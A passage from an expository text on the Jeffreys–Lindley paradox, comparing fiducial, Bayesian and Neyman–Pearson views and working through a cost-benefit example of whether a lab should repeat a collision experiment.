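For the 10,000 test scores with a mean of 100.3, the fiducial analogy gives the true mean a normal distribution centred on 100.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a mean of exactly 100 has zero probability. The Bayesian analogy can give it a high probability, but only if the analyst can compare the region with a draw from a population in which many regions have a mean of exactly 100. Haldane had such a population for his *Primula* genes, but nobody has an equivalent for a city's births.

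Lindley said something similar about confidence intervals. He thought that a 95% interval that just excludes the null should not surprise someone who also has a 95% belief in the null, because the interval is meant for people who start in ignorance, and someone who puts a lump of prior probability on the null does not. He did not make the same allowance for significance levels.

Wagenmakers and Ly take Jeffreys's side. They say he saw the paradox as the inevitable result of any reasonable definition of evidence. That conclusion depends on his requirement that support for a true null should grow with the data. Mayo and Spanos do not accept this requirement because they do not think data can single out an exact value. J. L. Cherry commented on Wagenmakers and Ly's article, and *The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Gray, Cherry and colleagues, 2023) presents the comment together with Wagenmakers and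 Ly's *Reply to the Comment by J. L. Cherry* (2023).

Lovric (2019), however, argues in *On the Authentic Notion, Relevance, and Solution of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the paradox divides the two approaches irreconcilably. He calls it the "Gordian Knot" of statistical inference and considers none of the proposed solutions entirely satisfactory. His view is too pessimistic about decisions, where the two approaches can agree if both sides state their assumptions.

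Suppose a laboratory director has to decide whether to repeat Stone's collision experiment. The repetition costs one unit of money, and it brings in G units if the true rate differs from 0.2 and nothing if it does not. The repetition is worthwhile on average if

(probability that the rate differs from 0.2) × G > 1

With even prior odds and the uniform prior, the probability is 11%, so G has to be more than 9.1. With a tau of 0.01, the probability is 83%, and G only has to be more than 1.2. The director can't put the p-value of 0.0027 into this formula, because it is not the probability of a hypothesis. Anyone who used it that way would go ahead for almost any G above 1.

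The p-value and the Bayes factor measure different things, but the director still has to decide which one to act on. A follower of Neyman and Pearson would have the director choose alpha before the experiment by weighing the loss from a pointless repetition against the loss from a missed discovery. This requires a judgement about which departures from the null are worth detecting. If the weights in that judgement match the Bayesian's prior and losses, both methods use the same cut-off for z and lead to the same decision. If the director instead keeps alpha at 5% or uses a uniform prior out of habit, that habit can lead the two methods to opposite decisions.
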